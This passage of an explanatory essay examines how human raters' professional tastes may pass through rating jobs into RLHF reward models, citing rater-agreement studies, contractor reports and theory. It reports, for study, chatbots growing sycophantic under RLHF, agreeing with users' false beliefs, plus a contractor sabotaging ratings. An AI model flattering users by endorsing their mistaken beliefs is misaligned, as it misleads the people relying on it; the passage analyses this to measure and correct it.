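This is weaker evidence for occupational norms than it first appears. Kumar and colleagues note that crowdworkers on small tasks tend not to read complicated guidelines, so the gap may partly reflect how carefully people worked. They also mention earlier experiments in which most people who were asked to write a comforting message wrote one with only moderate empathy. People who don't know what a very good message looks like may not recognize one, so the gap may also reflect a lack of expertise.

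The experts' agreement also depended heavily on what they were asked to judge. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), they reached 0.77 when judging how much practical advice a reply contained, but only 0.29 when judging whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Readers can see practical advice on the page but have to infer understanding. If the experts had shared a professional standard for what counts as understanding, they should have agreed more about it.

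Gemini, whose instructions included some worked examples, agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with one another. Median agreement was 0.60 between Gemini and the experts and 0.58 among the experts. Much of what the experts did could therefore be a skill people can learn from a good description, without years in a particular job.

In *The judgements of language-trained raters and doctors in a test of English*, Lumley (1995) studied the Occupational English Test, which health professionals trained overseas take to show that their English is good enough for the job. Ten doctors and ten raters trained in teaching English as a second language scored the same 20 recordings of role plays. Their judgments were broadly similar, and Lumley concluded that the test could rely on the language-trained raters.

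Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether language specialists rate more harshly than people from the occupation or untrained native speakers. Lumley's result is evidence against a simple version of the first premise, that doctors bring their own standards to whatever they rate. His panels were also larger than the trios who judged the news articles and the conversations. But the doctors were scoring English, for which medicine gives them no special standard. They might have differed from the language teachers if asked whether the candidates explained a treatment safely. A rating job can involve either kind of judgment, so a doctor might rate the clarity of an answer like everyone else but rate its medical caution differently.

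### What larger studies record about raters

Comparisons between professions usually involve few people. Much larger studies have examined raters' personal backgrounds, but they provide almost no evidence about occupation. One of the best known, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgments and pieces of writing by 1,484 people chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race. Some rated how offensive Reddit comments were. Others rated the politeness of emails, mostly written by managers at the energy company Enron or rewritten by other participants. The rest rewrote emails to make them politer or answered questions about a passage.

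Pei and Jurgens compared people's judgments by gender, age, race and education, but not by occupation. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the same comments about 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants did, and people in their early sixties rated them about 0.3 points more offensive than the youngest group did. College graduates found the same emails slightly less polite than people who had stopped at high school. In the reading task, people with graduate degrees gave more accurate answers. Pei and Jurgens suggest that this may be partly because they more often have jobs that involve reading, but the study did not test this.

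POPQUORN has a field called "occupation." In a new analysis of the offensiveness ratings, *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) compared the other categories in this field with "employed full-time," so the field appears to record whether people have a job, not what the job is. A full-time lawyer and a full-time copywriter would fall into the same category. Maurer and colleagues also analyzed three other large datasets of ratings of hateful or toxic comments. The characteristics they list for those raters include religion, income, moral beliefs and the use of online forums, but not occupation.

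Their analysis also weakened the findings on race and age. Pei and Jurgens had allowed for the fact that some comments are more offensive than others. They had not allowed for the fact that some people give higher scores to everything. A model that includes both looks like this:

score = a + b · (group) + (effect of the comment) + (effect of the person) + noise

Here b is the difference between groups that the researchers want to estimate. Without the effect of the person, the model treats 50 ratings by one unusually strict participant as if 50 strict people had each given one. When Maurer and colleagues added that effect, the estimated difference between Black and Asian participants hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. But its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, rose from 0.04 to 0.16, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Every other significant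 effect in the original analysis of offensiveness also lost its significance.

Race and age may still make a difference. With 262 people in this part of the study, the true gap between Black and Asian participants could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to +0.5 points. Pei and Jurgens analyzed politeness in the same way as offensiveness, so the politeness results may also be less certain than they look.

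The problem is worse for small panels of professionals. If three journalists each rate 50 articles, the 150 ratings still reflect the views of only three people. Having them rate another thousand articles would measure their views more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether other journalists agree. The same limit applies to the three experts on empathy. The result on fiction is more trustworthy, partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues had 28 MFA readers and accounted for differences between readers in their calculations.

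Maurer and colleagues also found that a rater's background can matter for some texts and not others. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older participants' scores more than younger participants'. Occupational norms could likewise affect only some judgments. Copywriters might make the same choices as other people on most pairs of chatbot answers and differ only when one answer has a much livelier opening. A study that averaged over all the pairs could miss this difference.

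### A study in which background did not predict agreement

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 165 crowdworkers in the United States classified political texts according to written rules. Each person classified 20 texts for one of 15 tasks, such as deciding whether a passage from a United Nations speech treats climate change as a security issue. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, then counted how often the crowdworkers agreed with them.

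Crowdworkers who knew more about politics, followed the news often or had a bachelor's degree at first seemed to agree with the researchers about 5 or 6 percentage points more often. Because some tasks were easier than others, the researchers also compared people within the same task and considered all the characteristics together. The differences then shrank to 2 or 3 points and were no longer significant. People who had taken related courses did no better than those who had not.

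This is evidence against the idea that people's backgrounds generally have a strong effect on their ratings, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Each task had only about 11 crowdworkers, and the margin of error for political knowledge was at least 9 points either way. The study also did not examine occupation. And it asked people to apply someone else's definition, whereas raters comparing chatbot answers often have to decide for themselves which is better, which gives their occupation's idea of good work more influence.

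The researchers also recruited five political scientists who specialized in the subjects of two of the tasks. Pairs of specialists agreed 93 percent of the time on texts that language models classified the same way, but only 60 percent of the time on texts the models classified differently. Agreement among the doctoral students fell by a similar amount, so the specialists' expertise did not lead them to read ambiguous texts the same way. Clearer instructions helped more. On another task, revised rules raised agreement among the doctoral students from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

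### Disagreement over chatbot answers

People who rate chatbot answers disagree often enough for occupational norms to matter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of human comparisons. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Leaving aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, raters favored different answers in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

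The researchers read samples of these disagreements to find out what caused them, and a single disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref, % | HelpSteer2, % |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Factual or other errors | 14 | 24 |
| Technical depth | 10 | 10 |

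In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other is 53 words long. A newspaper editor might prefer the short one, and a lawyer might prefer the one that covers every case. Ordinary raters disagree about length, layout and style, and many trades have firm rules about them.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from people's preferences, not from mistakes. But they sorted the disagreements by features of the requests and answers, not by the raters' jobs. Two copywriters might disagree about the necklace as often as a copywriter and a nurse, in which case occupation would explain none of the disagreement, however common it was.

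To find out, researchers would need more people than most existing studies have used. Suppose that editors choose the shorter answer 10 percentage points more often than everyone else, and that individuals within each group typically differ from their group's average by about 20 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need at least 63 editors and 63 other people, even if each person rated hundreds of pairs. None of the studies above compared that many members of a single profession with anyone else, and none tested copywriters, screenwriters or lawyers.

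## What the rating job itself rewards and screens out

A rater's taste affects the reward model only if the developer keeps the ratings it shapes. Developers test applicants, write instructions, compare raters' judgments with their own, have other contractors check the work, and drop raters who fall short. Each step can remove an occupational norm, leave it unchanged, or select for it, depending largely on whether the developer already shares the norm.

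### Entry tests

Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labelers. Candidates marked sensitive passages, ranked answers by overall quality, wrote replies to delicate requests, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers did the same marking and ranking, then looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75 percent of the time on both tasks and whose written replies averaged 6 out of 7. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective.

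A labeler with a strong professional habit can still pass a screening test that requires 75 percent agreement with the researchers. Suppose a copywriter agrees with the researchers on 85 percent of ordinary pairs. When one answer has a livelier opening, she always picks it, while the researchers pick it half the time. If a fifth of the test pairs differ in this way, she agrees with the researchers 78 percent of the time overall and passes. If two fifths do, her agreement drops to 71 percent and she may fail. But if the researchers also always pick the livelier opening, she scores 88 percent on the test with a fifth of such pairs and looks like an unusually good candidate.

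OpenAI could hardly have set a much higher standard for agreement, since researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The tests also didn't clearly produce a uniform group. The labelers who passed agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a separate group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without testing. The two groups may have rated material of different difficulty, but if the tests had removed most differences in taste, the tested group would probably have agreed more often than the untested one.

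According to *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of Meta's chat models, Meta also started applicants with a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Later tests required them to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers and to share enough of its team's preferences. A test of writing style favors people who write for a living, so it may select for whatever journalists, editors and copywriters have in common, even if nobody looks at an applicant's job.

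Training and testing can also lead people outside a trade to apply its standards. For *ICLE++* (2026), a collection of scored essays, a writing instructor taught more than 30 undergraduate applicants to judge traits such as persuasiveness, organization and vocabulary. The applicants then scored sample essays, and the researchers hired the six whose scores best matched the expected ones.

Some companies openly seek out professionals' standards, so they have little reason to filter them out. Mercor's standing advertisement for analysts, *Data Analysis Expert*, includes the promise "Your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against."

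How OpenAI tests applicants today is unclear. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training methods, found no further information on hiring and selection for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

### What the guidelines ask for

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, uses leaked documents to describe part of the current process. It reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating answers to real ChatGPT prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. The standard in one guide is accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm." The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were a person.

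Some rating instructions work against professional habits. A copywriter who has just written down that the user wants an oven temperature has less reason to reward a catchy opening. The instruction against sycophancy should discourage a salesperson from rewarding flattery. But people from different trades can understand "clear" differently. A lawyer may look for wording that allows only one reading, while a copywriter may look for short sentences.

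Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the same point about "helpful," which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater can be perfectly consistent, so asking either one the same question twice won't reveal the difference.

Guidelines can also override the standards labelers bring from their professions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A journalist who always puts accuracy first would have had to set that rule aside when labeling the training data, and only that data shaped the reward model.

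However, raters do not always follow instructions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), human raters had detailed written definitions of different kinds of harm and a procedure for applying them. They still flagged death threats with no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, without working through the procedure. The researchers think better training would probably help, but they consider it too expensive to retrain everyone each time the definitions change. Raters can therefore rely on first impressions even when they have detailed rules, but this result does not link those impressions to a profession.

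### How reviewers check the work

Some projects retrain raters who disagree with the designers. For *MENLO* (2025), a study of how close chatbots come to native quality in 47 languages, the researchers labeled practice examples themselves, and raters who matched fewer than 80 percent of those labels had to retrain. Raters who pass after retraining have learned to reproduce the researchers' taste, at least while the researchers are checking.

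Raters have a better chance of using their professional judgment when the checker asks for reasons. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project that evaluates chatbots in Russian, raters took an exam before the main work began. If a score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor for that subject read the rater's comments to judge how serious the difference was, so a lawyer who could explain a low score might get to keep it.

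The 15 raters for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, had to write a reason for every choice. Their team leader reviewed the English, French and Spanish work, and the raters reviewed one another's work in the other languages. Reviewers who share a profession with the raters they review could enforce its norms without noticing.

The *PRIMEAPE* raters earned an average of $25 an hour and took about 12 minutes per example. Other raters have less time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union co-authored the report and has an interest in showing poor conditions. The workers surveyed also earned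 much less than the specialists in xAI's and Mercor's listings.

Time pressure probably affects some professional norms more than others. A copywriter notices a dull first line at a glance, but a journalist needs several minutes to trace a claim to its source. Raters with little time should therefore be more likely to stop checking facts than to stop favoring engaging openings.

Insecure work gives raters another reason to please reviewers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of the feature about Katya, the former journalist working for Mercor, reports that she had to install monitoring software after she was hired and that other workers reviewed what her team produced. The project stopped two days after she started. Her next project was to grade real conversations on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. She was afraid of losing this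 job as well, so she worked until she had to sleep.

Longreads quotes the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, who lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Josh Dzieza writes, in a feature Longreads also excerpts, that earning decent money depends partly on each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics." A rater who can lose her income without warning, and doesn't know exactly how the platform measures her, has little reason to stand by her professional scruples when a reviewer disagrees.

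### What gets contractors fired

A contractor quoted in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) said that using AI is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP." OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and work finished suspiciously fast. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software or tell a contractor why they suspect AI.

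The ban on using chatbots helps protect occupational norms, because a copywriter who lets a chatbot do her rating submits its preferences instead of her own. But enforcement can also work against a copywriter who does the rating herself. If she writes quickly and likes dashes, she may have to hide both habits, and reviewers won't tell her which one looked suspicious. This pressure affects her written critiques more than her choice between answers.

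Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose honest raters choose the livelier opening 65 percent of the time, and saboteurs who reverse those preferences make 5 percent of the comparisons. The livelier opening then wins 63.5 percent of the time, and the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 0.62 to 0.55. Scattered sabotage weakens the preferences in the data, including those that come from a trade, but doesn't replace them with others.

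### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A rater who reads every word and a rater who flips a coin both hand in a list of choices. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: a principal, here the company, pays an agent, here the rater, for effort that it cannot observe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, built a model of it for preference data. In their model, a rater gives each pair real attention with probability η and otherwise picks at random. An expert rates some of the same pairs, and the chance that the two agree is:

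P(rater agrees with expert) = (1 + c · η) / 2

Here c measures how strongly the rater's and the expert's preferences agree. It is 1 if both always have the same definite preference, and 0 if their preferences are unrelated.

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, which is to show the rater some pairs twice without using an expert at all:

P(rater agrees with herself) = (1 + (1 − δ) · η) / 2

The term δ accounts for careful raters who change their minds. The table applies both formulas to three imaginary raters, with δ set to 0.1. It sets c to 0.6 for raters who mostly share the expert's taste and to 0.3 for one who shares less of it.

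| Rater | Agreement with the expert, % | Agreement with herself, % |
|---|---|---|
| Always attentive, mostly shares the expert's taste | 80 | 95 |
| Attentive half the time, mostly shares the expert's taste | 65 | 72.5 |
| Always attentive, shares less of the expert's taste | 65 | 95 |

Under the expert check, a careful copywriter whose taste differs from the expert's looks the same as someone who guesses half the time. A company that dismissed both would remove an occupational norm while believing it had only removed laziness. The repeat test would keep the copywriter, but it would also pass a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either, because the model is based on the assumption that inattentive people guess at random.

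Expert checks are expensive too. Liu and colleagues found that in three of the four real collections of preference data they examined, many pairs were such close calls that even an ideal check would need about 100 to 500 of a person's ratings to tell careful from careless work fairly reliably. If someone makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the company would have to inspect a few hundred of them. If it inspected only a few dozen, it could easily miss a taste that affects one pair in twenty.

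The researchers also calculated how much worse the company does when it bases pay on these checks than when it can see effort directly. If it pays a bonus to everyone who passes a threshold, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of ratings it checks. If pay rises steadily with the agreement rate, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other type of contract shrinks it faster. With four times as many checks, the loss falls to a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to slightly less than half under the bonus.

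In this model, the rater decides only how much effort to put in. A real rater can also choose whatever the expert likes, so better incentives could produce ratings that look more careful but contain less of the rater's own judgment.

### Raters who want to steer the chatbot

Some raters might care about the chatbot itself. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labelers who misreport their preferences to pull the policy toward what they want. For one existing training method, they proved that a single such labeler can, in the worst case, reduce the labelers' average satisfaction with the policy to near zero, even though the best policy would have brought it close to the maximum. In their example, a labeler who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by exaggerating a preference about something that none of them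 cares about.

A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. For a team of 40, about the size of OpenAI's in 2022, that is 2.5 percent. The proof relies on a theorem from voting theory, which states that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can leave most people badly off.

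The researchers also propose a partial solution, which requires extra assumptions about the available policies and the data. Their method estimates each labeler's preferences separately, takes the median, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Labelers then gain little by misreporting their preferences, and the gain shrinks as they supply more data.

A strategyproof method discourages dishonest ratings, but it isn't designed to remove a copywriter's sincere preference for lively openings. Taking the median can still limit her influence. Suppose five labelers value a lively opening at 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3 points, with the 3 coming from the copywriter. The average is 0.66, but the median is 0.1. If three of the five were copywriters who valued it at 3, the median would be 3.

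Few raters can behave as this theory assumes. Katya did not even know whose model she was training. The saboteur in Cox's article comes closer, but wanted to make the model worse, not to steer it toward particular preferences. The theorem shows how vulnerable a training method can be, not that professionals are exploiting the weakness.

### Whether training makes raters alike

Language examiners have long tried to make raters interchangeable. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes (2005) analyzed a test of German for foreign university applicants. In April 2002, 29 raters scored the writing of 1,359 people. All the raters were experienced teachers of German as a foreign language, and the test's organizers had selected, trained and monitored them.

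The raters still differed greatly in severity, with a gap of 4.26 logits between the strictest and the most lenient. Logits are the unit of log odds that the Bradley–Terry formula also uses. If a rater halfway between them was equally likely to give either of two neighboring grades, the most lenient would have chosen the higher one about 89 percent of the time and the strictest about 11 percent. Earlier studies that Eckes reviews also found that differences in severity remained after training, and in one case lasted three years.

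A rater's severity matters less when people compare answers, because only the gap between two scores counts. It matters more when people grade answers one at a time, as Katya did. But Eckes also found that raters were much less consistent across criteria than across examinees. A rater might be strict about language and lenient about content, which can change which answer wins when one has better language and the other has better content.

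All these raters shared a profession and had the same kind of careful training, yet they still differed, so neither is enough to give people one standard. Because the study had no raters from other professions, it can't show whether training would bring journalists and lawyers closer together.

A company can drop raters who contradict themselves instead of retraining them. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of dropping such raters in PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average.

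A filter meant to remove careless work can therefore make the standard stricter. This may be partly an effect of the scale, because the researchers counted two ratings of similar prompts as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, and someone who rates nearly everything above 90 will seldom do that. There is also little sign that the filter favors a particular group of people, since demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. The 18.6 percent refers to verdicts on prompts, not choices between answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

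### The old trade or the present job

When the guidelines or reviewers are clear about how to label something, a rater is more likely to follow them than the norms of her old trade. The company can retrain or drop her if she keeps disagreeing, while her former employer has no say. A norm from her old trade that openly conflicts with the instructions probably won't last long in the data, unless reviewers check too little of the work to notice it.

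A rater's profession influences ratings more when the instructions leave a word like "natural" undefined, or when the company hires people for their professional standards. Even then, the rater may have no settled view to apply, and a passing mood may affect the rating as well. In PRISM, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

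The second premise, that occupational norms survive the rules of the rating job, is therefore plausible for norms that the company shares or that its checks are too coarse to catch. The evidence is indirect and comes from published entry tests, leaked guidelines, mathematical models and language exams. It is reasonable to infer that the job's rules usually affect ratings more than occupational norms do, but nobody has measured how much more, and no developer appears to have published ratings that the same professionals made with and without its rules.

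## How raters' tastes pass into a reward model and then into behavior

Suppose that a taste for lively openings has made it past the entry test, the guidelines and the reviewers into the preference data. According to the third premise, the reward model learns this taste and training strengthens it. A small calculation shows how much training can strengthen a mild taste.

### A mild taste held by a minority

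Imagine pairs of answers that differ only in the first sentence. One opening catches the reader's attention and the other is plain. Thirty percent of the raters favor the catchy one with log-odds of 1, which means that each of them picks it about 73 percent of the time. The other 70 percent are indifferent and choose at random. The catchy opening then wins 56.9 percent of the comparisons:

0.30 × 0.731 + 0.70 × 0.500 = 0.569

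In the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.569 / 0.431), or about 0.28 points. A reward model that can recognize such openings will therefore score responses that have them about 0.28 points higher.

The policy that best balances the score against the drift penalty, whose weight is β, has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k · score), where k = 1/β

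The tilt strength, k, is large when the penalty is small. A lead of 0.28 points multiplies the odds of a catchy opening by e^(0.28k). If 20 percent of the policy's answers opened this way before training, the odds were 1 to 4. A tilt strength of 5 multiplies those odds by about 4, which raises the share to about 50 percent.

A company that wants cleaner data might show each pair to three raters, picked independently from the pool, and keep only the majority's choice. The catchy opening then wins 60.3 percent of the time, the gap widens to 0.42, and the share after training reaches about 67 percent. Majority voting makes the minority's taste show more strongly in the data because it removes some of the noise from the indifferent raters' random votes.

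| Tilt strength | Catchy openings with one rater per pair, % | With a majority of three, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 28 |
| 5 | 50 | 67 |
| 10 | 80 | 94 |

Suppose that another 30 percent of the raters, perhaps newspaper editors, dislike catchy openings just as strongly. The two groups' preferences cancel out, the win rate returns to 50 percent, and training leaves the share at 20 percent. They cancel out only if both groups rate the same kinds of answers. If copywriters rated all the advertisements and editors rated all the news summaries, the reward model could learn to score catchy openings higher in advertisements and lower in news summaries.

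These figures are invented, and they hold only if training reaches the best possible policy. They still show that the size of the effect depends on the mix of raters, how their votes are combined, and how hard the company trains against the result.

### When training makes a behavior more common

Real answers differ in many ways at once. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proved a result that covers this general case. Let g be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the answer's score. Then:

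share after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(k·r) over the policy's answers before training. The covariance, also taken over those answers, is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore makes a trait more common exactly when answers with that trait tend to have a higher weight e^(k·r). This holds whether the trait caused the high scores or merely accompanied them.

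For a trait that is either present or absent, the formula becomes:

share after training − share before = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the original share, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the trait. In the worked example, p(1 − p) is 0.16 and m₁ is about four times m₀, which gives the rise of 30 percentage points. The term p(1 − p) is tiny when the policy almost never shows the trait. If only one answer in a thousand had started with a catchy opening, the same raters and training would have raised the share to 0.4 percent.

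With light training, the change is close to k · Cov(g, r), so its direction depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score. In the worked example, at a tilt strength of 1, this approximation gives a rise of 4.5 points, compared with the exact figure of 4.8.

With heavy training, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the averages. Suppose every answer with a catchy opening scores 1, one in a hundred plain answers is outstanding and scores 3, and the other plain answers score 0. Light training makes catchy openings more common, but above a tilt strength of about 2.25 they become rarer than before training, because the outstanding plain answers become much more common. A taste that shows up early in training may therefore fade or reverse later.

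A company can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar theorem for this method, which depends only on how the scores rank. If only the opening affected the score, choosing the best of four answers would raise the share of catchy openings from 20 to 59 percent, however small the gap. Usually the answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, so a gap of 0.28 points changes the choice only when the scores are otherwise close.

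### A measure of bias in the ratings

Shapira and colleagues wanted to explain sycophancy, so the trait they studied was agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. They consider every pair made up of one answer that agrees and one that corrects the user. If P is the chance that people prefer the agreeing answer, their measure of bias is:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs

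If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the difference between the average scores of agreeing answers and correcting answers. With catchy openings in place of agreement, B in the worked example is 0.28.

Because B averages log-odds, a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose agreeing answers win 60 percent of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1 percent of the time in the rest. They win 54 percent of the comparisons overall, but B is about −0.1, so the reward model scores them lower on average. Similarly, the reward model could score a trait lower on average if raters from a profession slightly favor it in most cases but strongly object to it in a few.

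Real preferences never fit the formula exactly. A further theorem allows for this by subtracting from B a margin that grows with the reward model's average error. If all the win rates lie between 10 and 90 percent and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 points on average, the margin is 0.22. The bias of 0.28 in the worked example would still guarantee a positive gap, but a bias of 0.2 would not.

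### Tests on existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. They had a language model write 128 answers to each question, telling it to support the user in half and correct the user in the other half. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

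The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The proportion was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers then tested whether this score gap predicts the effect of selecting answers by score. They sampled several answers to each question from a different chatbot and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophantic answers became more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and rarer on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

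These results support the second half of the third premise, that pressure to score well strengthens whatever the reward model rewards. They are weaker evidence for the first half, because nobody measured B among the people whose ratings had trained the three reward models. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from different instructions, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length, so some of the gap may reflect a more encouraging tone or a different length.

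### The agreement penalty

If the score favors agreement, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues propose a corrected score for questions where the user is wrong:

corrected score = r − λ · A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ is (1/k) · ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that number is negative. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.28, the same as the score gap. Subtracting it from the score of every answer with a catchy opening would hold the share at 20 percent.

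The researchers proved that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, the corrected score leads to the policy closest to the result of ordinary training. The correction therefore preserves as much as possible of the rest of what the raters taught. Because a separate λ for every question would be impractical, the researchers also describe a version with one penalty for all questions.

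The penalty requires a program that can tell when an answer agrees with the user, which is hard if the answer does so by leaving out an awkward fact. A policy trained with the penalty may also learn to agree in ways the program misses. The paper doesn't test the penalty, though it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing during RLHF, so a chatbot that was already sycophantic stays that way.

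### Reward models that learned from professional writers

The theorems describe what happens if raters share a taste. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) provides the best evidence that a reward model can learn a real profession's taste. The paper uses 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers edited. Each edit counts as a preference for the new version over the old one, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. About 1,000 of the pairs went into training.

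The researchers tested their reward models on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five collections, four based on experts and one on the general public. The best model picked the preferred text 74 percent of the time. General-purpose language models and a leading reward model from early 2025 did little better than guessing. Some did especially badly when comparing a person's text with an AI's, because they tended to prefer the AI's.

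The reward model could also steer a language model's output. The researchers had a language model revise its drafts in several ways and used the reward model to rank the revisions. Nine experienced writers then compared texts from this process, including fiction, nonfiction and marketing. They agreed with the reward model 66 percent of the time, and 72.2 percent when its scores were more than one point apart.

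A thousand edits were enough to teach a reward model something about professional taste that general training had not. This fits the finding that MFA readers rejected AI prose that other readers slightly preferred. If most reward models learn from people like those other readers, the models should predict writers' preferences poorly.

It is less clear what the model learned. In every training pair, the worse text was an AI's first draft, so the model may partly detect AI prose instead of judging quality. About a quarter of the test pairs came from the same collection as the training data. There was also no second reward model trained on ordinary readers' edits of the same paragraphs. Those readers might have cut many of the same clichés, in which case the model has learned good editing in general and not a norm of the writing professions.

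Reward models also learn only part of what their raters prefer. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) compared a small reward model before and after it learned from 160,800 pairs that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features in each text, then estimated how many points each feature added to the model's score with the others held constant. Harmlessness rose from −0.85 points to 2.09. Eloquence, which was not a goal of the training at either stage, fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

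A text with an eloquence bonus of 0.81 points would win about 69 percent of comparisons with otherwise equal texts. A preference for good style can therefore stay in a reward model through a later round of training aimed at something else. But in 26 percent of the pairs, the model still gave the higher score after training to the answer people had rejected. Many of these human choices were probably doubtful, since GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with most of the ones that the reward model got wrong both before and after training. The model could easily fail to learn a taste that appears in few or ambiguous pairs.

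### Separate groups of raters

No published study appears to have trained separate reward models on ratings from people in different occupations. The nearest experiment, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), divides raters by gender, politics and ethnicity. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers from a shared set, all responding to questions involving gender. The researchers then trained separate chatbots on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven different starting models.

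| Ratings compared | Quality measured | Difference between the chatbots, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | Avoiding toxic language | 3.4 in favor of women's ratings |
| Liberals' and conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 5.0 in favor of liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.7 in favor of White participants' ratings |

The differences are modest, but they come from changing only the raters, so this is the most direct evidence that a group's judgments can affect a chatbot's behavior. Raters within each group disagreed considerably (their agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect), so a group doesn't need to be unanimous to have an effect.

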